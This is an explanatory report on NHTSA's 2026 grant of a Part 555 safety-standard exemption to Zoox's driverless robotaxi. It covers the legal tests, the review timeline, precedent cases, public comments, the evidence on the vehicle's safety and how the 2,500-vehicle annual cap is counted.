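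The safety-feature ground requires a feature to match the standard it replaces. Zoox could argue that sensors do at least as well as mirrors, but it would have more trouble naming a feature that replaces the required windshield glass. The low-emission ground has a more lenient safety test, and an electric car could qualify. However, both grounds are meant to help with development or field evaluation, which does not describe a permanent taxi business well.

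A manufacturer that applies on the overall-safety ground can offset a weakness in one part of the vehicle with a strength in another. It does not have to show that every missing item has an equally good substitute. This is a considerable advantage for a vehicle that departs from eight standards. The cap and the term are the same as for the two development grounds.

The public-interest finding is separate, so a vehicle could be safe enough and still be denied an exemption. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, released with the Zoox decision, suggests that applicants discuss matters such as innovation, accessibility, the environment and effects on labor. Under the guidance, NHTSA may also rely on conditions attached to an exemption to reach either finding, which is useful for a driverless car because its safety depends heavily on where and when it drives.

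### What the application must contain

Section 555.5 of the regulation, which NHTSA first issued in 1973, sets the general requirements for an application. According to eCFR's *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, an applicant must identify itself, name each standard or part of a standard it wants to be exempt from, say how long it wants the exemption to last, and explain why granting it would serve the public interest. It must also mark anything it wants NHTSA to keep confidential. Anyone who knowingly submits false information risks civil and criminal penalties.

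Section 555.6(d) adds the requirements for the overall-safety ground. The core is a detailed analysis of how the vehicle is at least as safe as nonexempt vehicles, which must include:

- how the vehicle differs from one that meets the standard;
- any safety features fitted as standard equipment that the federal rules do not require;
- the results of any tests in which the vehicle fails the standard, expressed as "comparative performance levels";
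- the results of any tests showing that its overall safety exceeds what compliance would achieve;
- other arguments for its overall safety.

The manufacturer must also show with evidence that compliance would prevent the sale of the vehicle, say whether it intends to comply once the exemption ends, and state that it will sell no more than 2,500 exempted vehicles in the United States in any 12-month period.

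The regulation was evidently written for equipment that performs differently from what the standard requires, such as a new kind of glass that a laboratory can test. A missing wiper has no performance to compare with the standard, so much of the case for a driverless car has to go under "other arguments", where NHTSA says it will consider descriptions of a company's engineering processes and independent assessments of them. The regulation doesn't require any information about how well an automated system drives, so NHTSA has to ask for it.

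To meet the requirement about preventing a sale, an applicant only has to show that the standards block its particular vehicle. They don't have to keep the company out of the driverless-taxi business, and Waymo's converted cars show that they don't. NHTSA accepts a statement that the standards prevent the vehicle's sale, a discussion of where the vehicle departs from them, and a justification of its overall safety, so an applicant that can prove the safety claim has little else to prove about sales.

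NHTSA also reads "sale" to include leasing a vehicle or operating it on public roads for commercial purposes, such as paid rides. Zoox needed that reading because it keeps all its vehicles. The summary in NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* therefore refers to a rule that would prevent Zoox from "selling, or otherwise commercially deploying" the vehicle.

### From filing to decision

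After a manufacturer files, NHTSA gives the application a number, puts a public copy in an online docket and announces it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. If the application is thorough enough, NHTSA invites public comment in the same notice. Otherwise it questions the applicant first and invites comment later.

Zoox's application went through the slower version of the process. NHTSA said in *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2025) that it would seek comment once it had enough information to consider the merits. The dates below come from that notice, the later request for comment and the docket list attached to NHTSA's grant notice (2026).

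| Date | Step | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Zoox files its application | 0 |
| 25 September 2025 | NHTSA publishes the notice of receipt | 34 |
| 15 January 2026 | Date on Zoox's answers to NHTSA's questions | 146 |
| 28 January 2026 | Date on six further appendices | 159 |
| 3 March 2026 | Date on the public version of confidential appendices | 193 |
| 11 March 2026 | NHTSA opens the comment period | 201 |
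| 10 April 2026 | The comment period closes | 231 |
| 30 July 2026 | NHTSA announces the grant | 342 |
| 31 July 2026 | NHTSA publishes the grant, which takes effect | 343 |

Establishing what Zoox was proposing took the first 201 of the 343 days, almost three-fifths of the total. The public then had 30 days to comment, and the decision took the remaining 112.

NHTSA asked about the vehicle's design, its automated driving system and the company's operations. Some of the January appendices have little to do with the eight standards. They include a rescue sheet, an emergency response guide and training material for first responders, who may have to deal with a crashed vehicle that has no driver to talk to.

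The public had 30 days to respond and submitted 120 comments. Commenters worked from redacted copies of the application, the appendices and Zoox's answers. Under the regulation, NHTSA holds no public hearing on an application before deciding it, but anyone interested may ask in writing for an informal meeting with an NHTSA official.

They also had no draft conditions to read. In the Federal Register, NHTSA asked what types of terms it should set if it granted the exemption, but it did not propose any. Yet NHTSA says it discusses conditions with the applicant before a grant and seeks its input. The agency then issues the first Operational Authorization, which contains the initial operating conditions, at the same time as the decision. This avoids another round of public comment, but it lets the company, and not its critics, comment on the actual conditions. NHTSA could have reduced this imbalance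 by publishing draft conditions with its request for comment.

NHTSA approved the application on 29 July, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026), and announced the decision the next day. A grant normally takes effect when the agency publishes it and covers only vehicles built from then on. However, an interim final rule announced with the Zoox decision lets the agency include vehicles built earlier.

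Whether NHTSA grants or denies an application, it must publish its reasons. But neither the statute nor the regulation sets a deadline for the decision, and several applications for driverless vehicles before Zoox's had been pending for a long time.

### Nuro, General Motors and Ford

General Motors applied in January 2018 to deploy a limited number of self-driving cars without steering wheels or pedals, based on the Chevrolet Bolt. NHTSA spent 15 months on the petition before it sought public comment, according to Just Auto. In December 2018, while the petition was pending, the agency removed a provision from part 555 so that it could publish requests for comment sooner (NHTSA, *Temporary Exemption From Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, 2018). In 2019 it requested comment on GM's petition and on one from Nuro, a maker of small delivery vehicles.

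Nuro applied for an exemption on 23 October 2018, according to Mondaq, and NHTSA granted it on 11 February 2020, 476 days later. Nuro relied on both the low-emission and the overall-safety grounds, according to Justia's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration February 11, 2020* (2020).

Nuro's vehicle, the R2X, was a much easier case than a robotaxi. It was electric, had a top speed of 25 miles an hour and carried only goods. Nuro needed relief from only three requirements of one standard, No. 500, which covers low-speed vehicles. In its grant notice, NHTSA listed them as mirrors, a windshield of the approved type, and a limit on how long the backup camera's picture may stay on after the vehicle leaves reverse. The windshield mattered less than it does in a Zoox because the R2X had no occupants to protect.

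The closer precedent is the Origin, which GM's self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, designed to carry passengers without a steering wheel or sun visors. Cruise announced the petition on 18 February 2022 in *Seeking NHTSA review of the Origin*, and GM dropped its Bolt petition in favor of this one. Five months later, NHTSA requested comment on GM's request for exemption from parts of six standards in *General Motors—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements*.

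In July 2023 Ann Carlson, then NHTSA's acting head, said the agency would decide on the petition for GM's Origin "in the coming weeks", David Shepardson of Reuters reported. The Teamsters union urged her to refuse it, citing danger to other road users and the loss of jobs. NHTSA had not decided by October, when one of Cruise's converted cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. GM shelved the Origin in 2024, and NHTSA never granted the petition.

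Ford applied in July 2021 for an exemption for a vehicle with an automated driving system and later withdrew its application, according to NHTSA's *Ford Motor Company*. By June 2025, only one company had received a part 555 exemption for an autonomous vehicle, as the law firm Sidley noted in *Department of Transportation Announces a Streamlined Regulatory Exemption Process for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

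Slow decisions by NHTSA make such failures more likely, because a company that waits a year and a half for permission lasting two years may have changed its vehicle, software or business plan by the time the agency decides. But NHTSA is not to blame for all of them. GM replaced its first vehicle with a better one, and Cruise's crash would have complicated any approval.

### In what sense Zoox is first

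Zoox says it is the first company to receive such an exemption for a purpose-built vehicle of its kind, according to Vimal (2026) in the trade publication Just Auto. Smart Cities Dive describes the exemption as NHTSA's first for paid public rides in purpose-built robotaxis.

Zoox holds the first general exemption for an automated vehicle that carries passengers and has no manual driving controls. Nuro received a general exemption earlier, but for a vehicle that carried only goods, and Zoox's 2025 exemption was a special exemption rather than a general one.

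### What NHTSA changed to speed up decisions

Ten weeks before Zoox applied, NHTSA announced that it would change how it handled exemption applications. In NHTSA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Streamlines Exemption Process*, Duffy said critics were right to complain of a process "taking years". In a letter of 13 June 2025 (NHTSA, 2025), the agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, gave two main reasons for the delays. Applications involving an automated driving system tended to need extensive follow-up questions, and NHTSA found it hard to write fixed conditions for the whole life of a vehicle whose software and service area would keep changing.

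The letter promised a remedy for each. NHTSA would publish fuller application instructions to cut down on questions. It would also grant exemptions subject to continuing oversight and adjust the operating terms later by letter, rather than settle every future condition in advance. The agency could then concentrate its first review on what the vehicle could already do. Simshauser expected decisions on most requests "within months rather than years".

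NHTSA began using the adjustable terms immediately. Simshauser had said the instructions would appear "shortly", but they took more than 13 months. NHTSA issued them as the interim guidance on 30 July 2026, too late to help Zoox.

The guidance is not binding. It separates the information that the law requires from what NHTSA would find helpful, and most of what it says about driverless cars falls in the second group. NHTSA suggests that applicants report how far the ADS has driven and list any incidents that caused death or injury, and any that damaged property on public roads in the past five years. It also suggests giving the shortest distance in which the ADS can stop the vehicle from its top operating speed, which would help fill the gap left by the brake standard. Other suggested topics include the conditions in which the system can drive, how it behaves after a crash, and how many vehicles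 each remote assistant supports.

These are sensible things to ask about, and NHTSA will probably contact an applicant that leaves them out. But the agency has chosen to request the most important evidence about a driverless car instead of amending part 555 to require it. In its notice about the guidance, NHTSA invited comments for 30 days, including suggestions for changing the regulation.

Zoox's application took eleven months, which only just counts as "months rather than years". NHTSA took 147 days to open Nuro's application for comment, with *Nuro, Inc.; Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption for an Electric Vehicle* (2019), and another 329 days to grant it. The agency took longer to open Zoox's application for comment, 201 days, but only another 142 days to grant it, even though Zoox's vehicle was faster than Nuro's, carried people and departed from eight standards.

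This fits NHTSA's account of the delays fairly well. The later stage, in which the agency used to work out permanent conditions, became much shorter, while the questioning stage did not improve without the new instructions. But two cases are weak evidence, and NHTSA already knew the Zoox vehicle unusually well from its investigation and the demonstration exemption.

The next applicant, Robomart, may have an easier time. It has applied to exempt a low-speed driverless vehicle from parts of Standard No. 500, the same standard as in Nuro's case. When NHTSA announced the Zoox grant, it was still making its initial evaluation of Robomart's application and had not yet asked for comment.

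## How NHTSA judged the vehicle safe enough, and who disagreed

To grant Zoox's application, NHTSA had to find that a car without a brake pedal, mirrors or wipers is at least as safe overall as a car that meets every standard. No federal standard exists for how the car drives itself, so NHTSA made that finding without one. Much of the disagreement over the decision comes from the lack of such a standard.

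### What NHTSA compared

NHTSA based the grant on an "overall safety level at least equal" to that of a vehicle that complies with every applicable standard. The compliant vehicle is hypothetical and does not need a human driver. A converted Waymo taxi would qualify as the comparison vehicle, even if its software drove much worse than it does now.

NHTSA's finding does not mean that the Zoox drives as well as a person. Baker Donelson likens the reasoning behind the grant to the BUILD 250 Act, a draft bill in Congress that would require makers of automated commercial vehicles to show that their vehicles are at least as safe as comparable ones with human drivers. Both tests require equivalent safety, but only the bill's test compares the vehicle with human-driven ones.

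When Morrison announced the grant in his speech *SAE ATS Keynote*, he said Zoox had demonstrated that its "vehicle design" was as safe as a vehicle that meets all the standards. He went further in a Reuters interview carried by Claims Journal, saying that the Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". The law requires only equal safety, so NHTSA did not need the stronger claim. Morrison also said in the interview that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would operate appropriately.

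Zoox supplied the evidence in its application. According to NHTSA's request for comment in the Federal Register, the application described the vehicle's safety features, the capabilities of its automated driving system (ADS) and the company's operating procedures, and included nine appendices to support Zoox's safety argument. NHTSA therefore had information about how the vehicle drives, but no federal standard to judge its driving against.

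The finding is more demanding than the low-emission test that NHTSA cited for Nuro's delivery vehicle in 2020, which a vehicle could pass while being slightly less safe than a compliant one. Zoox had to show that its vehicle was at least as safe as a compliant one.

### The case for leaving equipment out

Leaving out a part does not make a vehicle less safe if something else does the same job, or if the job does not need doing. Morrison made both arguments in his speech on why NHTSA wants to rewrite several of the standards it waived for Zoox. He was describing proposed rules for all vehicles that no human will ever drive, but the reasoning applies directly to the Zoox robotaxi.

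For the brakes, he said, what matters is that the vehicle meets reasonable stopping-distance requirements. Axios also uses braking as an example, saying an exemption decision depends on questions such as whether the vehicle stops in as short a distance as a car with a pedal. Stopping distance is the best sort of evidence available for any of the eight standards, because a test driver or a computer can command a full stop on a track and anyone can compare the result with the limit.

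Morrison also argued that a pedal in a driverless car could reduce safety if a passenger misused it. This is plausible, since a passenger who panicked and braked hard in fast traffic could cause a crash. But a passenger could also use the pedal to stop the car from hitting somebody, which Morrison didn't mention. It isn't obvious which would happen more often.

He gave a different reason for removing mirrors, wipers and defrosters. He said that an ADS doesn't need mirrors, and that without a human driver, safety doesn't require wiping and defrosting systems built to support one. The argument about mirrors is incomplete, because a Zoox still has to detect a cyclist alongside it.

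The software does that job along with the sensors, so it is hard to compare the equipment without also judging how well the car drives. NHTSA can measure a stopping distance without knowing when the ADS would brake, but it cannot say that the car's rear view is as good as a compliant car's without relying on some part of the ADS.

Morrison was more cautious about warning lights, which NHTSA regulates partly through Standard No. 101. He pointed out that a passenger might want to know about an air bag fault before deciding whether to ride, although some people argue that warning lights exist to inform the driver and have no use in a driverless car. No. 101 is not one of the eight standards in the Zoox exemption, but his point applies equally to the brake warnings in No. 135, because a passenger who knew of a brake fault could decline to ride.

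Morrison did not discuss window glass, for which the argument based on the absence of a driver is weakest. Zoox could still rely on its air bags, seat belts or brakes to make up for the wrong type of glass. To judge that trade-off properly, NHTSA would need to know how many injuries the glass might add and how many the other features might prevent. Neither the statute nor part 555 gives a formula for this comparison, so "overall safety" is a matter of judgment.

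### Why NHTSA did not set a standard for the driving

NHTSA acknowledged in the grant notice that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system. It added, in a passage that Axios quotes, that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding whether to grant an exemption.

The maker of a compliant car does not have to prove to NHTSA that its ADS drives well. Refusing Zoox an exemption because its ADS fell short of some chosen level would therefore hold Zoox to a stricter standard than Waymo, for a reason that has little to do with the missing pedal. This is a good argument about fairness between competitors.

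It is less convincing as a reading of the statute. Congress wrote "overall safety level", which is broader than compliance with the numbered standards. The Safety Act also defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance. A car whose software drives it into pedestrians is unsafe in that sense even if it meets every standard. NHTSA already applies this broader meaning to vehicles on the road. Morrison said in his speech that the agency had opened several investigations into vehicles with an ADS and secured multiple recalls.

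NHTSA could consider driving in its decision, though it may well be right that it cannot invent a numerical driving standard for one applicant. In its request for comment in the Federal Register, NHTSA said it could use the terms of an exemption to make sure the exemption is in the public interest and to oversee how the vehicles operate.

NHTSA took that course. Morrison said in his speech that the grant carries conditions that make the vehicle's operations more transparent and give the agency more oversight, because the vehicle is unusual and an ADS operates it. Zoox had to justify the car's design before it received the exemption, but if the cars drive poorly, NHTSA has to notice the problem in the company's reports and respond when they are already carrying paying passengers.

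This order is reasonable because serious crashes are rare, and nobody can learn how often a robotaxi has them without letting it drive a great many miles. But passengers and other road users bear the risk while NHTSA gathers the information, and most of them have no say.

Tesla has started building the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without human controls. Rob Grant, a former executive at the driverless-car company Cruise, told Axios that NHTSA's statement helps Tesla self-certify the car by removing any question about the performance of its driving system. The statement probably helps less than he suggests, because no standard covered the performance of automated driving systems before the Zoox decision either, so Tesla never had to certify it. Tesla's legal problem is equipment such as the brake pedal, which the statement doesn't address.

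NHTSA is trying to write the missing standard. Morrison said it would seek comment on "behavioral competencies", the things an automated vehicle should be able to do in traffic, and on ways to measure them. Federal law requires all safety standards, including this one, to be objective, practicable and repeatable. The agency has started developing tests and invited companies to take part at its research center in Ohio.

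NHTSA has also set up a consortium with SAE, which writes technical standards for the car industry, and put the budget at $5 million over three years. Morrison wants competency standards within the first year and the rest of the work within three. Zoox's exemption lasts two years, so it could expire before the consortium finishes. After the consortium finishes, NHTSA would still have to turn the results into a binding rule.

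### The public-interest finding

NHTSA had considerable freedom in making the separate finding on the public interest, because the statute doesn't define the term.

Morrison described the general benefits in his speech, saying that an automated system never dozes off, drives drunk or gets distracted, and that it could give disabled and elderly people more freedom to travel. He also said that exemptions let new technology reach the market and let the agency learn from its use. Baker Donelson reports that NHTSA expressly intended the reporting conditions to supply data for a national ADS standard.

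According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, the wide and safe deployment of automated passenger vehicles could prevent 1,442,000 accidents and 12,000 deaths a year and save $94 billion. These figures are of little use in judging this exemption because they assume that the vehicles are safe, which is the point in dispute, and that they are widely used. A few thousand robotaxis in a country with nearly 300 million registered vehicles could deliver only a tiny part of the benefit.

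The same objection applies to Morrison's remark about drunk drivers. A driverless car that meets all the standards also removes the risk of a drunk driver, so the remark supports automated driving in general, not the need for a car without a brake pedal. Better mobility is a benefit more specific to the Zoox if its unusual cabin makes it easier to use, but some passengers who cannot drive will also need help getting in and out, and a Zoox has no driver to help them.

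That leaves the data as the best public-interest argument for this grant. NHTSA wants to write a driving standard and has little information to base one on. An exemption lets it require reports it does not routinely receive from companies whose cars comply. The argument depends on the quality of the reports and whether NHTSA uses them.

### The unions' objections

The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transportation unions, asked NHTSA to deny the application entirely. Its letter was one of the most critical of the 120 public comments. The federation's affiliates include public transit workers, who will share the road with the vehicles and whose jobs robotaxis may eventually threaten, but the letter focuses on regulation and safety.

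The federation's main objection was to "governing by exemption". It argued that if NHTSA approved Zoox, other companies would apply on similar terms, and the conditions in one company's permit would become the standard for the whole industry without a rulemaking. It quoted NHTSA's own guidance, which says that an exemption is not a way to excuse a vehicle merely because compliance would be inconvenient or not suit the maker's preferred design. For a design very different from anything on the road, the guidance suggests that the maker consider asking for a new rule instead.

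Morrison, speaking for the agency, said in his speech that Congress created exemptions largely because it expected that NHTSA could not, and should not, rewrite the standards quickly enough to keep up with every new design. NHTSA is also pursuing the rulemaking that the unions want. It has proposed changes to five standards, including the one on brakes, and plans more.

NHTSA has the better legal argument. The overall-safety ground has no exception for a maker that could have chosen another design. The guidance that the unions quoted warns against using convenience as the only reason, but Zoox also had to prove equal safety. The federation also overstated the limits when it wrote that the request went far beyond the "narrow exemptions" in the Act, because the Act sets no maximum number of standards that an exemption can cover.

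The worry about precedent is harder to dismiss, because until NHTSA adopts a driving standard, conditions written for individual companies will partly substitute for one. But refusing the exemption would not have produced a standard any sooner, and it would have deprived NHTSA of data that could help it write one.

The unions also asked how passengers would get out of a vehicle without driver controls after a crash or a system failure. The emergency documents that Zoox had already filed cover rescue from outside, which matters most if passengers are injured. Morrison said that NHTSA's new guidance for the whole industry would cover crashworthiness and behavior after a crash. The lack of a driver who could help is a better reason for concern than the missing controls, because passengers don't need a steering wheel to get out. That concern applies equally to a Waymo.

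Another complaint was that Zoox gave too little detail about its operating domain, meaning the places, weather and traffic in which the system can drive safely. The federation wanted enforceable limits and NHTSA's approval before any change, and it largely got them. Morrison said the first Operational Authorization sets operating conditions suited to what the ADS can already do, and the agency can adjust them as the system develops.

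On cybersecurity, the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO warned that someone might gain unauthorized access to the vehicles or interfere with their controls. It said these risks in many ways exceed those of "non-exempt, human-operated vehicles". NHTSA, however, compares Zoox's vehicle with a compliant car that has an ADS. Such a car also depends on software and remote connections, so this comparison would not count the added risk against Zoox. The risk is still real, and Morrison did not name cybersecurity among the topics for the new guidance. According to Baker Donelson, NHTSA did require a way to order the whole fleet to stop if the agency identifies an imminent danger. This would limit the damage from an attack only if the order still reached the cars.

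If NHTSA approved the application, the federation also asked for reports on malfunctions, remote human interventions and other significant departures from expected performance. According to Baker Donelson, the conditions include a similar requirement for monthly reports on events such as lane departures and times when the ADS disengaged. The federation also wanted a ban on marketing the vehicles to public transit agencies, which concerns jobs much more than safety.

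### Support from industry, and a request for a clearer test

The Consumer Technology Association (2026), a trade group, supported the application, as did the R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation. The most useful supportive comment came from MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle parts makers. MEMA does not usually comment on individual exemptions, but it did so here because it thought the case raised wider questions about rules written around human drivers.

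MEMA supported exemptions as long as evidence shows that the vehicle is at least as safe as a compliant one. It asked NHTSA to judge whether the Zoox achieves the purpose of each standard, performs at least as well, and has suitable backups and fail-safe behavior. It also argued that new technology can do better than old equipment, citing camera systems, which can offer a wider view and smaller blind spots than the mirrors they replace.

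The camera example only partly supports Zoox. In an ordinary car, a person looks at the camera's picture, so NHTSA can compare the camera's view with the mirror's without evaluating the driver. It cannot do that with a Zoox. MEMA's legal summary also emphasizes the legal basis for developing and testing a new safety feature, whereas Zoox applied on the basis of overall safety. A feature that works better than a mirror would help on either basis, but Zoox's required NHTSA to consider the whole vehicle.

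MEMA's most important request was for NHTSA to "clearly articulate how equivalence of safety is evaluated" for unconventional vehicles, using transparent and objective criteria. NHTSA responded with the interim guidance it issued with the grant.

That meets part of the request. An applicant now has a better idea of what to send but still cannot predict how NHTSA will weigh, for example, shorter stopping distances against a windshield of the wrong type. Some discretion is unavoidable with unusual vehicles, but NHTSA could publish the weight it gave each feature in past decisions, which would make later decisions easier to predict and challenge.

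### What Zoox's safety record can show

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter vehicle safety rules, objected to the lack of evidence. *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) quotes the group's general counsel, Peter Kurdock, as saying that Zoox had offered "lots of promises" and that "there really was no data behind the promises". The group's president, Cathy Chase, told Axios that there was no evidence yet that autonomous vehicles are safe.

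NHTSA answers that Zoox did demonstrate equivalent safety, but Morrison was talking about the vehicle's design and Kurdock about its operation on public roads, so both could be right. Zoox might have good brake tests but poor evidence about its driving. Outsiders cannot tell how much data the confidential parts of the application contained.

Chase's statement goes too far as a description of the whole industry. A week before the grant, Claims Journal reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, had found Waymo's vehicles much safer than human drivers. Although that result does not apply to Zoox, which uses different software in a different vehicle, it shows that researchers can measure how safely a robotaxi drives when they have enough information.

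They have much less for Zoox. The company says that more than half a million people have ridden in its vehicles, according to Funk and O'Neil. This figure shows considerable use, but a crash rate is calculated from miles driven, which can't be worked out from the number of riders. Four people who share a trip count as four riders even though the car makes the journey once, and the figure leaves out the miles that the cars drive empty.

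IIHS says that most companies do not report how many miles their autonomous vehicles drive, which makes it impossible to calculate a crash rate from the federal reports. Comparing the number of crashes with that of human drivers can also be unfair to the companies, because they report many minor incidents, whereas human drivers tend to report a crash only when it causes significant damage or injury.

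The ridership figure would be weak evidence of safety even with a perfect record. If each of 500,000 riders traveled three miles alone, the vehicles would have carried them 1.5 million miles in total. US drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, so average drivers would have about three over that distance. If Zoox had none, that would be encouraging, because average drivers would have only about a 5 percent chance of doing as well by luck. One or two crashes would not settle whether Zoox was safer than average drivers. The national crash rate is also an imperfect comparison for city streets, because it includes long stretches of highway.

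Deaths are far rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles on US roads in 2024. At that rate, average drivers would cause about 0.02 deaths over 1.5 million miles, so the robotaxi would almost certainly cause none over that distance, whether it drove well or badly.

In June 2026 a Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas because it could not detect heavy smoke in its path, according to Quartz (2026). Zoox recalled the software on all 105 vehicles the following month. The company told NHTSA in its recall report that it knew of no other such event and no injuries.

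One incident cannot show how often the vehicles fail, and the quick software fix counts in Zoox's favor. But the failure was unrelated to the eight waived standards. A brake pedal, a mirror and wipers would not have helped, because nobody was there to use them. A car with that equipment and the same software would probably have done the same thing, and it would not have needed an exemption.

NHTSA knew about the incident when it granted the exemption a few weeks later. That is consistent with its view that an exemption decision is about the vehicle's equipment, and it shows how heavily the exemption relies on its conditions. The data collected under those conditions may eventually be enough to judge the rate of less serious crashes, which are more frequent than fatal ones. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, researchers would need about 250 million miles without a death to say with 95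 percent confidence that the death rate is below the national average. A fleet of 2,500 robotaxis, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would take two and a half years to cover that distance, six months longer than the exemption lasts.

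## What the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year counts

Congress set the limit of 2,500 vehicles, and NHTSA had no power to give Zoox more, however safe its vehicles were. Under section 30113(d) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that seeks an exemption on the basis of overall safety is eligible only if it will sell a maximum of 2,500 exempted vehicles in the country during "any 12-month period". NHTSA could have set a lower number, because it may grant exemptions on whatever terms it considers appropriate, but it gave Zoox the maximum.

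For exemptions based on economic hardship, Congress instead limited eligibility to manufacturers that build no more than 10,000 vehicles a year, and did not cap how many exempted vehicles they may sell. A struggling company that built 8,000 cars last year could in principle sell 8,000 this year under an exemption, more than three times Zoox's annual limit.

### Where the number came from

The exemption power began as relief for very small producers. The 1968 law that created it concerned vehicles "produced in quantities of less than 500", according to the Monthly Catalog's *Public laws, 90th Congress*, an index of government publications.

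In April 1972 Senator Warren Magnuson introduced a replacement, S. 3474, on behalf of the Department of Transportation. The bill, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Authorization Act of 1972* (1972), would have allowed exemptions for hardship, for new safety features and for vehicles without an ordinary combustion engine, but only for manufacturers that built no more than 10,000 vehicles a year. It had no 2,500-vehicle limit and did not offer exemptions on the ground of overall safety.

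Congress passed a different version that October, the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act Amendments of 1972*. It kept the 10,000-vehicle test for hardship and opened the other grounds to manufacturers of any size. It also added the overall-safety ground, which Zoox later used, and limited every ground except hardship to 2,500 vehicles.

The law gives no reason for choosing 2,500. The June hearing on S. 3474 does little to explain the number, because Senator Vance Hartke, who presided, confined it to the budget. But the change between the bill and the law suggests a purpose. When only small manufacturers could apply, their size limited the number of exempted vehicles. Once General Motors and Ford could apply too, Congress needed another way to stop exemptions from replacing the standards, and the cap on vehicles was probably its answer.

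The number has not changed since. Congress reworded the section in 1994, when it moved the Safety Act into Title 49, and amended it in 1998 to cover bumper standards.

The current wording, from 1994, leaves some doubt about whether the cap applies to each exemption or to each company. It ties the number to "the exemption", so a manufacturer might argue that it could have 2,500 vehicles of one model and 2,500 of another under separate exemptions. But in 1972 Congress wrote that "no manufacturer" was eligible to apply for more than 2,500, which sounds more like a cap on the company, and the 1994 rewording was not supposed to change the substance. NHTSA's rule for vehicles built in two or more stages, also in part 555, applies the number "per manufacturer", according to eCFR. Zoox therefore probably can't double its allowance by adding a second model. An exemption for another company, such as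 Robomart, would not reduce Zoox's allowance.

### Counting vehicles that nobody sells

Read literally, the limit might not restrict Zoox at all, because it covers vehicles "to be sold" and Zoox keeps its fleet. Carrier Management reports that the company cannot sell any of the vehicles to the public, so a literal count would always be zero.

The wording of the Act gives this reading some support. The general ban on noncomplying vehicles in the U.S. Code lists selling a vehicle and introducing it into interstate commerce as separate acts, but the limit mentions only sales. The same subsection measures hardship applicants by their "production", so Congress could have written the limit to count vehicles as they leave the factory.

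But the literal reading would undo Zoox's exemption along with the limit. The overall-safety ground applies only where compliance would prevent a manufacturer from "selling" a vehicle, and a company that never sells vehicles could not meet that test. If "selling" includes running a paid taxi service, then "sold" should too, two subsections later. Zoox accepted the limit in its application, according to NHTSA's request for comment.

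NHTSA uses the broad meaning in both places. Its interim guidance treats paid rides as a sale. The guidance's instructions for the safety-feature ground also apply the limit to vehicles "sold or otherwise manufactured for commercial use on public roads". The instructions for Zoox's ground mention only vehicles sold, but the broad definition of a sale leads to the same result.

The guidance is not binding, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. NHTSA has at least been consistent. In a May 2022 letter, indexed as *30112 30113*, its chief counsel, Ann Carlson, described general exemptions as allowing noncomplying vehicles "for sale or other commercial deployment". She was answering a lawyer's question about a fleet that a manufacturer planned to operate itself and not sell to ordinary consumers. A court would probably agree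 with NHTSA. Otherwise, robotaxi companies either couldn't use this ground at all or could use it without limit, and Congress probably didn't intend to give a taxi company unlimited exemptions while allowing General Motors only 2,500 vehicles a year.

Under this reading, Zoox could not avoid the limit by leasing its robotaxis to another operator, because NHTSA counts leased vehicles too. Vehicles for use abroad would not count, since the limit covers only the United States. Vehicles that Zoox used only for tests or free demonstrations under some other permission presumably would not count either, because those are not commercial uses.

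The limit restricts how fast the fleet can grow but does not set its maximum size. Each vehicle counts once, when it is sold or enters commercial service, so a robotaxi that enters service in 2026 and is still carrying passengers in 2028 is not counted again. Scrapping a vehicle does not free its place in the count, so its replacement counts as another vehicle. The 2025 demonstration exemption instead limited the number of vehicles operating at the same time, initially to fifty.

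The limit applies to the number of vehicles, not to rides, fares or cities. If 2,500 robotaxis each made 20 paid trips a day, they would make more than 18 million trips a year. Under section 30113(d), Zoox could put them all in Las Vegas or divide them among ten cities, but NHTSA uses its operating conditions to control where they drive.

### A worked count

Suppose Zoox makes 400 robotaxis in the first 12 months of the exemption, to the end of July 2027, and puts each into paid service immediately. The unused 2,100 do not carry over, because adding them to the second year's 2,500 would mean deploying 4,600 vehicles in 12 months, which the statute forbids. Zoox can deploy at most 2,500 in the second year, for a two-year total of 2,900.

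The usual figure of 5,000, which appears in the title of Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*, is therefore a maximum. Zoox can reach it only by using the full allowance of 2,500 in each of the two years, because any allowance left unused in the first year doesn't carry over to the second.

The start of each 12-month period is less certain. The periods could be fixed, with one starting on 31 July 2026 and the next a year later. Or the limit could be rolling, so that Zoox could deploy at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period, whatever day it starts. The table shows where the two methods differ.

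| First 12 months | Second 12 months | Two-year total | Most in any 12 months | Fixed periods | Rolling periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 in August and September 2026 | 2,500 from October 2027 to July 2028 | 2,900 | 2,500 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 400 in June and July 2027 | 2,500 from August to December 2027 | 2,900 | 2,900 | Allowed | Not allowed |
| 2,500 from May to July 2027 | 2,500 from August to October 2027 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Allowed | Not allowed |
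| 400 at any time | 4,600 at any time | 5,000 | At least 4,600 | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The rolling method fits the statute better, because "any 12-month period" naturally means whichever 12 months someone chooses to check. Fixed periods would also let a company deploy 5,000 vehicles within six months, 2,500 just before the anniversary and 2,500 just after, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 2,500 in any 12 months.

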